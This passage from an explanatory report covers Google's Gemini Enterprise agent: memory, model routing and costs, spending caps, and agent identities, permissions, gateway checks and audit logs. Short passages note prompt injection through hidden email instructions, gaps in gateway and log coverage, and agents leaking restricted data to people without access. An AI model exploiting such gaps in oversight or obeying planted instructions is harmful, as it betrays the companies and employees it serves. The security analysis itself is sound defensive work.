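Users of the Gemini Enterprise app don't see these four categories. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* describes a profile with the user's name, role and industry, a list of saved memories, and learning from past conversations and connected sources such as email and calendars. Users can save a fact by starting a message with "Remember that".

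### How the agent stores and finds a memory

Google's developer platform keeps active conversations in sessions and long-term memory in a separate service called Memory Bank. It is unclear whether the Gemini agent uses Memory Bank itself, but the design is common.

Storing a memory takes two steps, which *Context Engineering Sessions Memory* (2025) calls extraction and consolidation. In extraction, a model reads a conversation and picks out what seems worth keeping, such as the end date of Norwood's contract. In consolidation, the system compares the new item with existing memories and adds it, merges it with an older one or replaces the older one. The model may save a guess as a fact during extraction, or fail to notice during consolidation that "Norwood" and "Norwood Holdings" are the same customer.

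To find memories later, Memory Bank uses embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that a search for "two-wheeled vehicle" can find a note about a bicycle. A common measure of how close a question *q* is to a memory *m* is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖)

The software calculates this for the stored memories and adds those with the highest scores to the model's input.

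The formula doesn't account for whether a memory is true or still current. Suppose a user asks who reviews proposals for a certain project. A six-month-old memory naming Roberto scores 0.93, while a ten-day-old memory naming Ana, who has taken over, scores 0.91 because its wording is slightly different. The outdated memory therefore ranks first. A developer could make old memories count for less, for example by halving their scores every 90 days. Roberto's would then fall to 0.23 and Ana's only to 0.84. But a two-year-old memory about the length of Norwood's contract would lose more than 99% of its score, even if the contract hadn't changed. Good consolidation would avoid the problem by replacing Roberto with Ana when the change happened, if the system received that information.

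### Outdated memories and conflicting documents

Gemini often won't learn what a team has decided, according to Reynar, whose essay appeared the day after Google's announcement. He uses an example from Google's documentation, in which a user asks Gemini Enterprise to remember that Roberto Moreno should review all new proposals for Project Walby. The rule applies to the whole team, but the software saves it only in that user's memory. When a colleague asks who should review a proposal, Gemini has to search old messages. It may find a discussion that names Roberto and an earlier one that names somebody else, with no sign of which person the team chose. If Roberto later hands over the job, each person whose memory contains the old rule has to correct it separately.

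Reynar's company sells a competing shared memory, and the essay reports no test of Google's product. The argument still follows from how Google describes the feature, and the danger may be greater with the Gemini agent. The agent shares one set of memories with its sub-agents and across every program where people use it, so if it saves the wrong reviewer while working in Gmail, it could repeat the error in a Slack answer and in an overnight job.

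Google's shared alternative is Projects, where a team can collect files and notes in one place, and linked files stay up to date with the originals. Reynar's objection, that someone has to remember to record each decision, is fair, and it applies to most company wikis too. Reynar would instead have software detect decisions in messages and propose updates for a person to confirm. But that person may approve a wrong update without reading it. Reynar also acknowledges that the company hasn't finished the part that would keep most of its shared memory current.

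Google's example also shows a smaller problem, which is that the wording of a memory can change. The user says that Roberto should review the proposals. When the user later asks for a list of saved memories, the agent replies that proposals should be "sent to" Roberto for review. The change is harmless here, but a similar rewording could matter in a rule about who may approve a discount.

When documents conflict, the most useful protection is a link to the source of each claim. A manager who sees that the 10% discount comes from a May email and the 5% discount from a contract drafted in September can settle the matter quickly. Companies that connect their own programs may have to set up these links. In October, Google Cloud's release notes described a setting that developers can use to show source links for custom MCP connectors.

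### Files that too many people can open

Mitchell reports that Gemini Enterprise respects existing permissions when it searches other programs. This protects a confidential file only if its permissions are set correctly. Suppose someone in personnel once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake, and nobody opened it for two years because nobody knew it was there. Then an employee asks the agent how much the company usually pays a sales assistant. Without breaking any rule, the agent searches everything the employee may open, finds the spreadsheet and puts the figures in its answer.

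Ordinary search can expose the same file, but the employee would have to search for the right words and open it. An agent does both while doing another task. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often this happens with Google's product. A company can reduce the risk by looking for widely shared files before it connects Drive or SharePoint, and by starting with a few connectors. A separate danger is that connected sources can contain text written by attackers.

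### What people can inspect and delete

The controls in the Gemini Enterprise app and Workspace differ for each kind of knowledge:

| | What a user can do | What an administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | View, change or delete them | Turn memory off for everyone |
| Learning from conversations and connected sources | Turn it off, source by source | Choose which sources users may connect |
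| Past chats in Workspace | Delete them, if the administrator allows it | Decide whether users can keep or delete them |
| Skills | Edit their own and turn off others | Approve, suspend, disable or delete them |
| Connector activity | See sources where the answer links to them | Trace individual tool calls |

Memory is on by default, unlike skills. Google Cloud doesn't describe any way for an administrator to read or correct an individual employee's memories, which protects employees' privacy but makes a widespread mistake hard to fix. If a dozen employees' memories list the wrong reviewer for Project Walby, the administrator can ask each of them to delete the memory or turn memory off for the whole company.

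Deleting chats involves a similar conflict. Administrators can prevent users from deleting their conversations, according to Google Workspace's *Manage Gemini in Workspace conversation history settings*. Android Authority explains that companies may have a legal duty to keep such records, although employees value being able to ask a sensitive question without leaving a permanent trace. In August 2026, Google Cloud extended its tracing for connectors to cover the whole path of a request, including the tool's execution. An administrator could use this to check whether the agent queried the sales database before it reported a figure.

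Information the system has inferred is harder to remove than information a user has saved. Google Cloud writes that when a user disconnects a source, memory "no longer gathers insights from it", but this doesn't specify what happens to the insights it already has. If the sales manager deletes an email about Norwood's financial troubles, a memory based on that email may remain. To delete such memories reliably, the system would have to record which emails each memory came from, and rewrite any memory that combined the deleted email with others.

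## Which model does the work and what it costs

The Gemini agent can run on different models because the surrounding software keeps the record of the job, the skills and the permissions. Dotson reports that simple tasks might run on Gemini Flash, a small, fast model, and long ones on the much larger Gemini 4 Argon. Customers can also choose Anthropic's Claude, and Google has promised to add more models from other companies, including open ones, which anyone can download and run.

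The prices below come from Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*, which lists what developers pay to use the models directly. Google may charge differently for the Gemini agent, but this list is the best public guide to what its work costs.

| Model | Intended use | Price per million tokens in December 2026 (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Quick, simple or high-volume tasks | $0.75 / $3.75, doubling on 1 January 2027 |
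| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | General use in the Gemini Enterprise app since November | $1.50 / $7.50 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | The same | $3 / $15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | The same | $4 / $20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Long tasks and advanced reasoning | $4 / $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | An alternative to Google's models | On a separate list for partners' models |

Europa Press adds two more specialised families, Omni for images and other media and Gemma for light work on local devices.

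Input is everything the model reads, and output is everything it writes, including its reasoning. A two-line answer can therefore come with a charge for thousands of tokens that the user never reads.

The software can swap one model for another, but the models don't behave identically. A skill that works well on Argon may fail on Flash if its instructions are long or require judgment. A company that lets the software choose the model should therefore test its important skills on every model it permits.

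### Why Google offers Claude

Google has two plausible reasons to offer Claude, even though it competes with Anthropic to build the best models. The first is that customers want the choice. A company may already have instructions that work well with Claude, or may find that Claude reads its contracts more accurately. Using Claude inside Google's product lets the company keep Google's connectors and controls, although it still has to check how Claude handles its data. The second is that Google earns money when customers use Claude through Google Cloud, which already sells partners' models to developers. Google has also invested in Anthropic.

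The other explanation is that Google's own models weren't good enough. In August, Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that in July Gemini 4 was still in pretraining, the first stage of training. So Google was preparing to launch the agent while its strongest new models were late or unfinished.

The delays probably made Claude more useful to Google in October, but they don't explain why Google has promised more outside models. Google also gives its own models better terms. According to Google Cloud, Argon reached the Gemini Enterprise app on 13 October, with a setting that would be on by default from 27 October. Claude arrived on 15 October, but an administrator has to turn it on, and Google charges for it by usage. Google doesn't appear to have published the best evidence, which would be how often customers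 choose Claude for jobs that Argon could also do.

### How a router chooses

Choosing a model for every job would be tedious, and most employees have no reason to know the difference between Neon and Carbon. Routing automates the choice. A full router works in three steps:

1. It estimates how difficult the job is, from the wording of the request, the amount of material or the tools required.
2. It picks the cheapest permitted model that is likely to be good enough.
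3. It checks the result and, if the model has failed, gives the job to a stronger one.

*ADK 2.0*, a developer's project for Gemini Enterprise, uses a cheap Flash-Lite model to label each question. An ordinary function then uses the label to send the question to one of several Claude models, keeping the strongest for hard reasoning. Many routers do only these two steps. *ADK 2.0* also blocks personal data from models that don't meet the company's rules, and attaches the reason for the choice of model to every answer.

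The router must also be cheap to run, because its cost reduces the savings from routing. Gemini CLI's *Model routing* describes an experimental option in which a Gemma model on the user's own computer makes the routing decision instead of a hosted model.

The first step is the hardest to get right. "Prepare a briefing for Thursday's meeting with Norwood" looks like a simple request to find and summarise some documents. It becomes difficult only when the agent finds that the contract and an email give different discounts, or that Norwood also buys through a subsidiary. A weaker model might miss both problems, and its briefing would then contain nothing to trigger the router to escalate.

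### What Google has disclosed about Smart Routing

The Gemini agent's Smart Routing feature chooses a model for each job from those an administrator permits. In Clark and Balasubramanian's *What sports cars can teach us about optimizing AI token spend (Q&A)* (2026), Clark, a Google product director, describes splitting a single task between models. A faster, less capable model does most of the task and consults the strongest one only when needed. Clark was talking about Gemini Enterprise in August, before Google announced the agent, so Smart Routing may not work this way.

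Clark also says that such choices let organisations become more efficient "without ever having to sacrifice output quality". No router can guarantee that, because it has to predict how well a model will do before the model does the work. Google doesn't appear to have published how much Smart Routing saves, how often it picks a model that is too weak, or which signals it uses. Google Cloud's *Overview of model routing* describes a separate product that directs developers' requests to specific models, and it contains little about how the agent chooses.

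If the customer pays by the token, Google earns more when the router picks an expensive model, but under a fixed subscription Google saves money when the router picks a cheap one. These incentives don't mean that Google biases the router's choice, but a customer would want to see which model did each job.

Workalizer's *Gemini 3.5 Thinking Bug* relays a Workspace subscriber's complaint that, in an earlier product, sessions set to Gemini 3.5 Thinking had run on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This is one user's account on a company blog, so it can't show how common the fault was. But an administrator with a record of the model used in each session could have checked the claim in minutes.

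### A worked example

Suppose a company gives the agent 1,000 jobs a month, of which 900 are simple and 100 are hard. The token counts here are assumptions, and the prices are those for December. In the first batch, every job reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000. On Argon, each costs

0.05 × $4 + 0.002 × $20 = $0.24,

and on Flash each costs $0.045. In the second batch, the simple jobs are the same, but each hard job goes through many turns, reading 2 million tokens in total and writing 50,000. That costs $9 on Argon.

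| | Everything on Argon | Simple jobs on Flash | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1: all jobs the same length | $240 | $64.50 | 73% |
| Batch 2: hard jobs much longer | $1,116 | $940.50 | 16% |

The router moves 90% of the jobs in each batch, but in the second those jobs account for only 19% of the original bill. If *s* is the share of the bill from jobs the router can move, and *r* is the cheap model's price as a fraction of the expensive one's, the saving is *s*(1 − *r*). Flash costs 18.75% as much as Argon in December but 37.5% as much from January, so the savings on the two batches then fall to 56% and 12%, even if the router moves the same jobs.

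These figures assume that the router makes no mistakes. If it sent ten of the hard jobs in the first batch to Flash, that would save another $1.95. But if an employee whose time costs $40 an hour then spent half an hour repairing just one of the results, the repair would cost $20. Nine such repairs would cost more than the $175.50 that routing saved.

Checking the work also costs money. If Flash tried every job in the first batch and Argon redid the 100 hard ones, the total would be $69, barely more than with a perfect router. But that total excludes the cost of identifying those 100. If Argon did this by rereading the source material for every job, the reading alone would add $200, and it would have been cheaper to use Argon from the start. Escalation therefore works best where a simple script can check the work.

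For long jobs, the discount on repeated text can save more than changing models. Google Cloud charges $0.20 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price, for text that Argon reads from a cache (a store of input it has already processed). If 80% of the input for the hard jobs came from the cache, each would cost $2.92 instead of $9. The company would save $608 on the 100 hard jobs, compared with $175.50 from routing the simple jobs to another model.

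The two methods can conflict because one model can't use another's cache. Argon can read a 200,000-token history from its cache for 4 cents, while Flash would have to read it afresh for 15 cents. Switching to Flash for a single step would therefore cost more, even though it is normally the cheaper model. A sub-agent with its own short input avoids this problem.

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

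The bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price fell by 98%, a customer would still pay more once usage grew more than fiftyfold. Agents can easily increase usage that much. An employee who used to ask a chatbot a question that took 2,000 tokens might now give an agent a job that takes 2 million, a thousand times as many.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said nearly 500 of the company's cloud customers had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in the previous year, according to CIO Dive. A trillion tokens of uncached input would cost $750,000 on Flash at December prices and $4 million on Argon. Real bills would differ because output costs more and cached input costs less.

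Prices can also rise. Until the end of November, Google refunded half the price of Argon in credits, so the effective price doubled on 1 December. Customers can end up on a more expensive model without choosing it. On 26 October, Argon replaced Flash as the default for new experiments in AlphaEvolve, Google's system for generating and improving programs. Anyone who had left the setting alone started paying Argon's prices.

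Google says its new TPU 8i chip will help to keep costs down. According to Europa Press, the chip offers 80% better price-performance than the previous generation. A dollar would then buy 1.8 times as much computing, so the same work would cost about 44% less. The 80% figure is Google's own and concerns Google's costs, so customers benefit only if Google passes the saving on through lower prices or larger allowances.

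Google Cloud offers Argon and Carbon at half price if a request can wait for spare capacity. From January, Argon at half price will cost only a third more than Flash at the standard rate, so a company might prefer Argon, the stronger model, for overnight work. But it is unclear whether the Gemini agent can use this discount, and an agent that runs the model 40 times in sequence might have to wait 40 times.

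### What happens when the money runs out

A long-running agent can keep running up charges overnight with nobody watching. In August 2026, Google announced hard monthly limits on AI spending for each project (Kelly, 2026, *Google targets AI cost efficiency with new FinOps features for Gemini Enterprise*). A project is the unit in which Google Cloud groups a customer's services and charges. Google Cloud had already invited customers to try such caps in a private preview.

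Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains how spending caps work. Google sends email alerts when spending passes 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget. Once spending exceeds the budget, Google blocks new requests but finishes those already under way and charges for them. The block isn't instant, and the customer pays for any overshoot, so Google recommends setting the cap slightly below the real limit.

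A job can take many requests to the model, so a cap can stop it partway through. If the Norwood briefing needs 40 requests and the project reaches its cap during the 23rd, the model finishes that request and doesn't start another. By then the agent may have emailed Priya for the September figures but written none of the briefing. It is unclear whether the Gemini agent saves its place and resumes on its own. If nobody lifts the cap, the block lasts until the start of the next month, when the meeting may be over.

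An administrator can lift the cap sooner, though services may take up to an hour to recover. The cap then won't trigger again that month unless someone also raises the amount. Lifting it to finish one urgent briefing could therefore leave a runaway job's spending uncapped for the rest of the month.

Caps can also stop work too early. Google Cloud generally compares them with estimated costs at list prices, ignoring discounts and credits. While Argon's half-price offer lasted, a project with a $1,000 cap might have stopped after about $500 of real spending.

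Companies that charge AI costs to departments will probably find it simplest to give each department its own project. A cap can cover only one project, and Google Cloud doesn't support caps for labels or groups of projects. If sales and finance share a project, a runaway job in sales can block the finance team's work. Developers can cause the same problem, because the cap for Gemini Enterprise also covers Google's coding tools. Even with separate projects, a company still has to decide who should pay when finance's agent spends an hour on a request from sales.

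### What customers pay for, and what has no price yet

Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus start at $30 per user per month, according to Gonzales's *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock* (2026). Google Cloud's *How billing works in Gemini Enterprise* explains that each licence adds to a pool of usage that everyone on the same edition shares. When a feature uses up its pool, it stops working until the pool resets, unless the company has agreed to pay for extra usage. A company can also choose an edition with no licence fee and pay for everything it uses.

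Gonzales compares token charges with licence fees for a pilot with 25 people who together use 25 million input and 2.5 million output tokens a month. On Gemini 3.7 Flash, the tokens would cost about $28, against $750 for licences. The gap narrows for heavier users. For 500 people using 200 times as many tokens in total, the monthly token charge would be $11,250 at 2027 prices, against $15,000 for licences. Gonzales notes that the token figures leave out memory, computing and storage, and that the comparison doesn't count the usage included with licences. The comparison also assumes a cheap model, whereas $30, the monthly price of one licence, would pay for only three of the long Argon jobs in the worked example.

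Companies can get 10% off eligible token costs if they commit to a monthly amount for one year, or 20% off for three years. They owe the full amount even in months when they use less, and the unused part doesn't carry over. With the 20% discount, a company that uses less than 80% of what it planned would pay less without the commitment. Three years of token use is also hard to predict for a product still in private preview for customers.

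A few employees can use up a shared pool before others get to it. Administrators can limit each person's share, but Google Cloud's *Configure pay-as-you-go usage above quota* states that this limit applies only until the pool runs out. After that, the monthly cap is the main protection against one person's expensive jobs.

Google doesn't appear to have published a separate price for the Gemini agent. Its notices for 5 to 20 November, which Releasebot reproduces, cover new models, connectors and prepaid credits, but no charge for the agent. It is therefore unclear how much of a multi-day job an ordinary licence would cover, or whether Google would charge for storing the job's files and state while the agent waits for a reply.

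The cost of coworker agents is even harder to estimate, because each has its own email address, calendar and storage. If Google required a $30 licence for each one, a company with 200 of them would pay $6,000 a month before they did any work. If it charged only for usage, an idle agent might cost almost nothing, and companies would have little financial reason to delete agents they no longer needed.

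## Agents with their own company accounts

Suppose a company sets up a coworker agent to handle the sales team's contract renewals, with the invented address `renewals@agents.company.com`. Its Workspace account comes with a mailbox, a calendar and Drive storage that lasts from one job to the next. Workspace accounts normally appear in the company directory too, so colleagues could look the agent up as they would a person.

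Europa Press reports that a team works with such an agent as if it were another person. In Workspace, a team member could mention it in Chat to ask when Norwood's contract ends, assign it a comment in a Doc that needs newer figures, or copy it into an email.

Docs records which account made each change, so the agent's edits should appear in a document's version history under its own name. If the agent changes Norwood's discount from 5% to 10%, a colleague can see the change and restore the earlier version. Version history covers only changes, so it wouldn't show which other files the agent had read.

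### One request under two arrangements

The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it work under an employee's login. It can then open everything that person can open, and other programs record its actions as the employee's own. A separate account is meant to solve both problems. Suppose the sales manager asks for the September sales to be added to Norwood's account plan, a shared document:

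| | Under the manager's login | With its own account |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can open | The plan and the sales spreadsheet, but also the manager's mail, staff reviews and salary files | The plan and the sales spreadsheet, which the manager has shared with it |
| A search for "Norwood September" | Also finds a draft review criticising the salesperson who handles Norwood | Finds only the plan and the spreadsheet |
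| Version history | Shows the manager's name | Shows the agent's name |
| If the agent enters a forecast by mistake | Colleagues assume that the manager did it | Colleagues know to check the agent's other edits |
| If the figures are in an email from Priya | The agent reads it in the manager's inbox | Somebody has to forward it |

*Agentes compañeros Gemini* (Blanco, 2026) sums up the advantage as sharing folders instead of keys, because an employee shares one Drive folder with the agent rather than lending it a personal access token. The drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that an agent with narrow access will sometimes fail because it lacks a file. A busy manager may respond by sharing the whole sales drive, which would bring back much of the original problem.

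In an arrangement between these two, an agent has its own identity but uses a person's access. It gets this access through OAuth, a standard that lets people authorise a program to use their account without giving it their password. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, when an agent acts for a user, the logs show both identities. The company can then tell which agent acted and for whom, but the agent may still have access to more than it needs. If the manager lets the agent read Drive, the permission could cover the salary files as well as the sales figures.

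Most companies would probably use both kinds of access. Someone preparing their own briefing wants an agent that can read their inbox, while an agent that manages a team's renewals calendar has to keep working when one person is on holiday.

### Registration

Google requires companies to register each agent and manage it separately, like an employee, Europa Press reports. Google Cloud Community's *Securing the agentic era* adds that the registry and the agent's identity link its actions to a "specific lifecycle owner", the person responsible for the agent from its creation to its removal. If the renewals agent unexpectedly starts emailing customers, security staff can look up what it is for and whom to contact.

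A register includes only the agents that somebody has added to it. If an employee uses their own password to run another company's agent on a laptop, that agent won't appear there. Google's own management list can also mislead, because it contains only the agents an administrator has added by hand, according to Google Workspace's *Manage Gemini Enterprise agents for Workspace users*. All others follow the company's general settings, so an administrator could see three agents on the list while 300 were running.

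### Agent Identity and cryptographic attestation

A password proves only that whoever typed it knows it. Attestation ties a program's identity to the place where it runs. Google operates the servers that host the agent, so it can confirm which agent is running there before it issues any credentials. In outline, Agent Identity works like this:

1. When a company deploys an agent, Google Cloud gives it a unique name that follows SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs. The name combines the company's own domain for agents, the Google service that hosts the agent and the path to the agent on that service.
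2. Google Cloud issues a certificate, a signed file that links the name to a public key. The agent's environment holds the matching private key. Each certificate lasts 24 hours, and Google Cloud renews it automatically.
3. To use another Google Cloud service, the agent requests an access token, which Google ties to the certificate.
4. The agent and the service check each other's certificates before they exchange data. The service accepts the token only if it comes from the holder of the certificate.

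The last step depends on digital signatures. The agent's environment uses its private key *sk* to calculate a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*), where *m* is data that differs for every connection. The service takes the public key *pk* from the certificate and runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ). In practice, only someone with *sk* can produce a signature that passes, and the service never needs to see *sk*. The service must also check that the certificate is genuine, using a trust anchor, which is a certificate from an authority it already trusts. According to Google Cloud's *Managed workload identity*, Google supplies both the agents' certificates and the trust anchors.

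This protects well against stolen credentials. If a thief copies the agent's token from an error report, it won't work on the thief's computer, which lacks the private key. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes the tokens as usable only from the agent's intended environment. The same design protects against impostors, because a second "Renewals agent" deployed with identical code gets a different SPIFFE name and none of the original's permissions.

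The protection is weaker with outside services that don't support it. Google Cloud also lets agents connect with an API key (a long password for programs) or, though it recommends against this, an ordinary username and password. The outside service then has no way to distinguish the agent from anyone else using the key. When a company uses Agent Identity with Gemini Enterprise and Agent Gateway, only the gateway decrypts employees' credentials, so the agent can't reveal them in an email or a log.

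Attestation also doesn't show whether a request is good or bad. If the agent misunderstands its objective and deletes the wrong folder, or an attacker misleads it with instructions hidden in an email, the request still carries a valid signature. NHI Mgmt Group's *Google Vertex AI agents still need cloud neutral authorization* makes the related criticism that identity alone doesn't determine what each request may do, for which user and with whose approval. The analysis draws on a blog post by Descope, which sells software for this purpose, but the point is sound. Google's answer is to add permissions and a gateway.

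A coworker agent has two identities, an email address that colleagues see and a SPIFFE name that Google's servers check, and it is unclear how Google connects them. Someone who receives a message from the renewals agent can't inspect the agent's certificate, and has to trust that the company's mail system let only the agent use that address.

### Permissions that an administrator approves

According to Europa Press, coworker agents receive detailed, role-based permissions, which administrators always approve. A role is a set of permissions for one kind of work. The renewals agent might have a role that lets it read contracts and edit account plans but not delete either. The system would then block any attempt to delete a contract, regardless of the model's reasoning.

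Google Cloud manages such permissions through a system called IAM (identity and access management). Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* presents agents as a new type of account holder, separate from people and from the service accounts that ordinary programs use. Administrators can grant access, deny it, and set a boundary that an agent can't cross whatever other permissions it has. If *G* is everything an administrator has granted, *D* everything the company has denied and *B* everything inside the boundary, the agent can use

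*E* = (*G* ∖ *D*) ∩ *B*.

If someone gives the renewals agent access to the sales database and, by mistake, the payroll database, the agent still can't read payroll if its boundary includes only sales data. The boundary therefore protects against careless grants, unless the same person sets both the grants and the boundary carelessly.

Choosing the right role is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* explains that traditional service accounts behave predictably, whereas an agent works out its own steps towards a goal. An administrator can read a payroll program and list the files it needs, but nobody can make such a list for an agent told to "keep our renewals on track". Administrators will therefore be tempted to grant it more access than it needs.

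Administrators also can't realistically approve every file an agent reads. Dotson reports that coworker agents can access only the context that the user or team members provide. If any colleague can share a file with the agent, its access depends on many small decisions that no administrator sees. Approving each one would make sharing too slow for daily work, so Google's promise of approval probably covers roles and connections to other systems, not individual documents.

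Google Workspace's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents* states that, by default, agents may request access to any Workspace data. An administrator can turn this off for all agents and then allow particular ones through the management list, whose settings take priority. The list offers only two choices for each agent. "Trusted" lets it request access to all Workspace data, and "Blocked" gives it no access. A trusted agent may still need a user's consent before it gets access.

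Google wrote these instructions before it announced coworker agents, and those agents may have more detailed settings. For now, a cautious company could turn off general access and allow only the agents it has reviewed. This takes more work for each new agent, but an agent the company overlooks would have no access to Workspace instead of potentially wide access.

### Agent Gateway

Permissions are useful only if some software checks them each time the agent acts. Agent Gateway does this for traffic between agents and other systems. Suppose the renewals agent tries to change Norwood's record in Salesforce. Following Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the check would work roughly like this:

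1. The agent's request goes to the gateway before it reaches Salesforce.
2. The gateway looks up the Salesforce tool in Agent Registry, the company's library of approved agents and tools.
3. A service called Identity-Aware Proxy confirms the agent's identity and checks whether it may use this tool.
4. If the company has turned on Model Armor, Google's content filter, it looks for sensitive data and signs of an attack.
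5. The gateway forwards the request or blocks it, and records what happened.

By default, the gateway blocks tools the company hasn't registered and traffic it hasn't explicitly authorised. So if a salesperson asks the renewals agent to send its customer list to a new charting website, the request should fail until someone approves the website. A company can also allow an agent to read from Salesforce but not write to it, or to use one tool but not another.

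How much the gateway protects depends on its settings. Companies can run the permission check in a trial mode that records violations without blocking them. This is a sensible way to start, since a wrong rule could stop legitimate work across the company, but the check won't block forbidden actions until the company turns trial mode off.

The gateway may also not be on. Google Cloud's *Route Gemini Enterprise traffic through Agent Gateway* shows that an administrator must create a gateway and connect it to the app before agent traffic is routed automatically, although Google Cloud's overview describes the routing as automatic without qualification. Europa Press reports that the new agents' traffic passes through Agent Gateway, so Google may set this up for coworker agents itself. Administrators can quickly check which gateway the app uses in its security settings.

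Three other limits matter for coworker agents:

- For Gemini Enterprise, the gateway controls only outgoing traffic. It can stop the agent from contacting a forbidden tool, but it doesn't filter the requests that people and programs send to the agent.
- Rules about particular tools or about reading and writing rely on the Model Context Protocol. The gateway can examine the details of requests in that format, but with other web traffic it can't look inside in the same way.
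- One gateway can govern at most 5,000 registered resources. Europa Press reports that Google wants companies to be able to deploy hundreds or thousands of agents, and every agent and tool counts towards the limit.

Even a well-configured gateway lets through a permitted action with the wrong content. If the renewals agent may update deals in Salesforce, it can mark Norwood's renewal as agreed when Norwood has only asked for a meeting. Google offers optional "semantic governance" policies that take context into account. Such a policy might stop an agent from combining tools in a harmful way, for example by reading salary data and then emailing someone outside the company. A policy that recognises when a deal has been marked as agreed too early would be much harder to write.

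It is unclear whether an agent's work inside Workspace, such as editing a Doc, goes through the gateway. On 24 November 2026, Google announced MCP servers for Workspace that any customer can use. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presents these servers together with Agent Gateway as a way to provide common security controls for agents. An agent that edited documents through such a server could go through the same checks as one that used Salesforce.

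### Audit logs

According to Europa Press, Google says it attributes each action to the agent that took it, which should help companies notice unusual behaviour early. If the renewals agent normally opens 40 files a day and one night opens 4,000, a simple rule can alert security staff, although the agent will already have opened some of the files by then. The log does not stop the agent by itself, but it helps the company limit the damage and find the cause.

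The log may also omit the most important detail, which is who requested the action. When an agent uses a person's access, Google Cloud's logs name both, but when a coworker agent uses its own account, the entry may name only the agent. If five people gave the renewals agent tasks that afternoon and one of them told it to raise Norwood's discount, an investigator would need to match the entry to a message in Chat or a comment in a Doc, which someone may have since deleted. A good log would store the requester's name and the original request with each action.

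In autumn 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, asked companies that build or use agents 30 questions, with a deadline of 20 November. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* that the questions cover tamper-evident logs, six-part agent IDs and isolation between sessions.

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change an old entry without leaving a trace. One common method links the entries with a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes. The software calculates a code for each entry *e* from the entry itself and the previous code:

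*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

If someone edits entry 50, its code and all later codes change, so an auditor who kept a copy of the latest code would notice. This matters for agents because an administrator who set up an agent badly might also have the power to edit its log. The method can't detect actions that the software never recorded, such as those an agent took in a system the log doesn't cover.

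### Does a coworker agent see only what people share with it?

Google's strongest privacy claim for coworker agents is that they see only what users or team members provide. This is plausible if "provide" means that the agent's account has permission to open something. But many people would take it to mean that someone deliberately chose to show the agent each file, and Drive's ordinary rules make that unlikely.

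Access spreads most easily through groups. In Workspace, every member of a group can open files shared with that group. If an administrator added the renewals agent to the sales team's mailing group so that it received the weekly update, the agent would also gain access to everything people had shared with the group over the years and anything they shared later, though none of them would have had the agent in mind.

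Folders can cause a similar problem over time. Sharing a folder in Drive normally gives access to everything inside it, including subfolders and files added later. The manager might share the Norwood folder with the agent in October, when it holds a contract and three account plans. In December, a lawyer might save a note there about suing Norwood. Unless the lawyer restricts the note, the agent can read it and might mention it in a briefing that the manager forwards to the customer.

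It is less clear whether a coworker agent could open files that are open to the whole company, like the salary spreadsheet in the earlier example. That depends on whether Google counts the agent's account as part of "everyone". The separate domain for agents might exclude it, but one organisation can have several domains, so the agent's address alone doesn't show whether it has access.

A company in the private preview could test this in an afternoon by putting a different nonsense phrase, such as "purple walrus 17", in each of five test files and asking the agent to find each phrase.

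| Where the phrase is | Did someone share it with the agent? | Should the agent find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A file shared with the agent's address | Yes | Yes |
| A file shared with a group the agent belongs to | Only through the group | Probably |
| A file added to a subfolder after someone shared the main folder | Only through the folder | Probably |
| A file open to everyone at the company | No | Only if "everyone" includes agents |
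| A private file | No | No |

If the agent found the phrase in the private file, Google's claim would be false. Finding the phrases in the second and third files would be consistent with Google's wording, but the company would need to check its groups and folders before adding any agents.

A coworker agent can also pass information between people who have different access. Suppose Priya shares the company's profit margins with the renewals agent so that it can check discounts. A new salesperson who isn't allowed to see the margins then asks for the lowest price the company could accept from Norwood. The agent has permission to read the margins and the salesperson has permission to talk to the agent, so every check passes and the salesperson gets the number. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its access on behalf of someone who has less.

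A stricter design would let the agent use a file only if everyone who will see the answer may open it. If *A* is the set of files the agent can open and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the sets that each reader can open, the safe set is

*A* ∩ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ.

Suppose the agent can open 25 sales files and 15 finance files. The salesperson can open all the sales files, and Priya can open all the finance files and 10 of the sales files. In a Chat conversation with both of them, the agent could safely use only those 10 sales files, a quarter of what it can open. The agent becomes less useful as more people join a conversation, because it can safely use only the files that all of them can open.

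Even if the system filters files, the agent could still reveal restricted information from its memory. After checking a discount for Priya, it might save the fact that Norwood's price can't go below €360,000. The salesperson could later get the figure from that memory without the agent opening the spreadsheet again. To prevent this, the system would have to attach the spreadsheet's permissions to every memory that came from it. The UK regulator's question about isolating sessions concerns the same danger.

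Google hasn't publicly explained how coworker agents handle people with different access. Until it does, the safest approach is to give a coworker agent only files that everyone who can talk to it may read. A company that needs help with confidential margins could create a second agent for finance alone. The company would have to pay for and supervise more agents, but keeping them separate wouldn't depend on a model's judgment about what to reveal.

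### What Google left open

It is still unclear which agents receive accounts. Europa Press writes that the agent becomes a team member if a company configures it that way, while Dotson writes that the Gemini agent can "spin out" coworker agents. A company might have hundreds of coworker agents within weeks if any employee could create one in a conversation. Allowing only administrators to create them would slow that growth, but employees would wait longer and might use outside tools instead.

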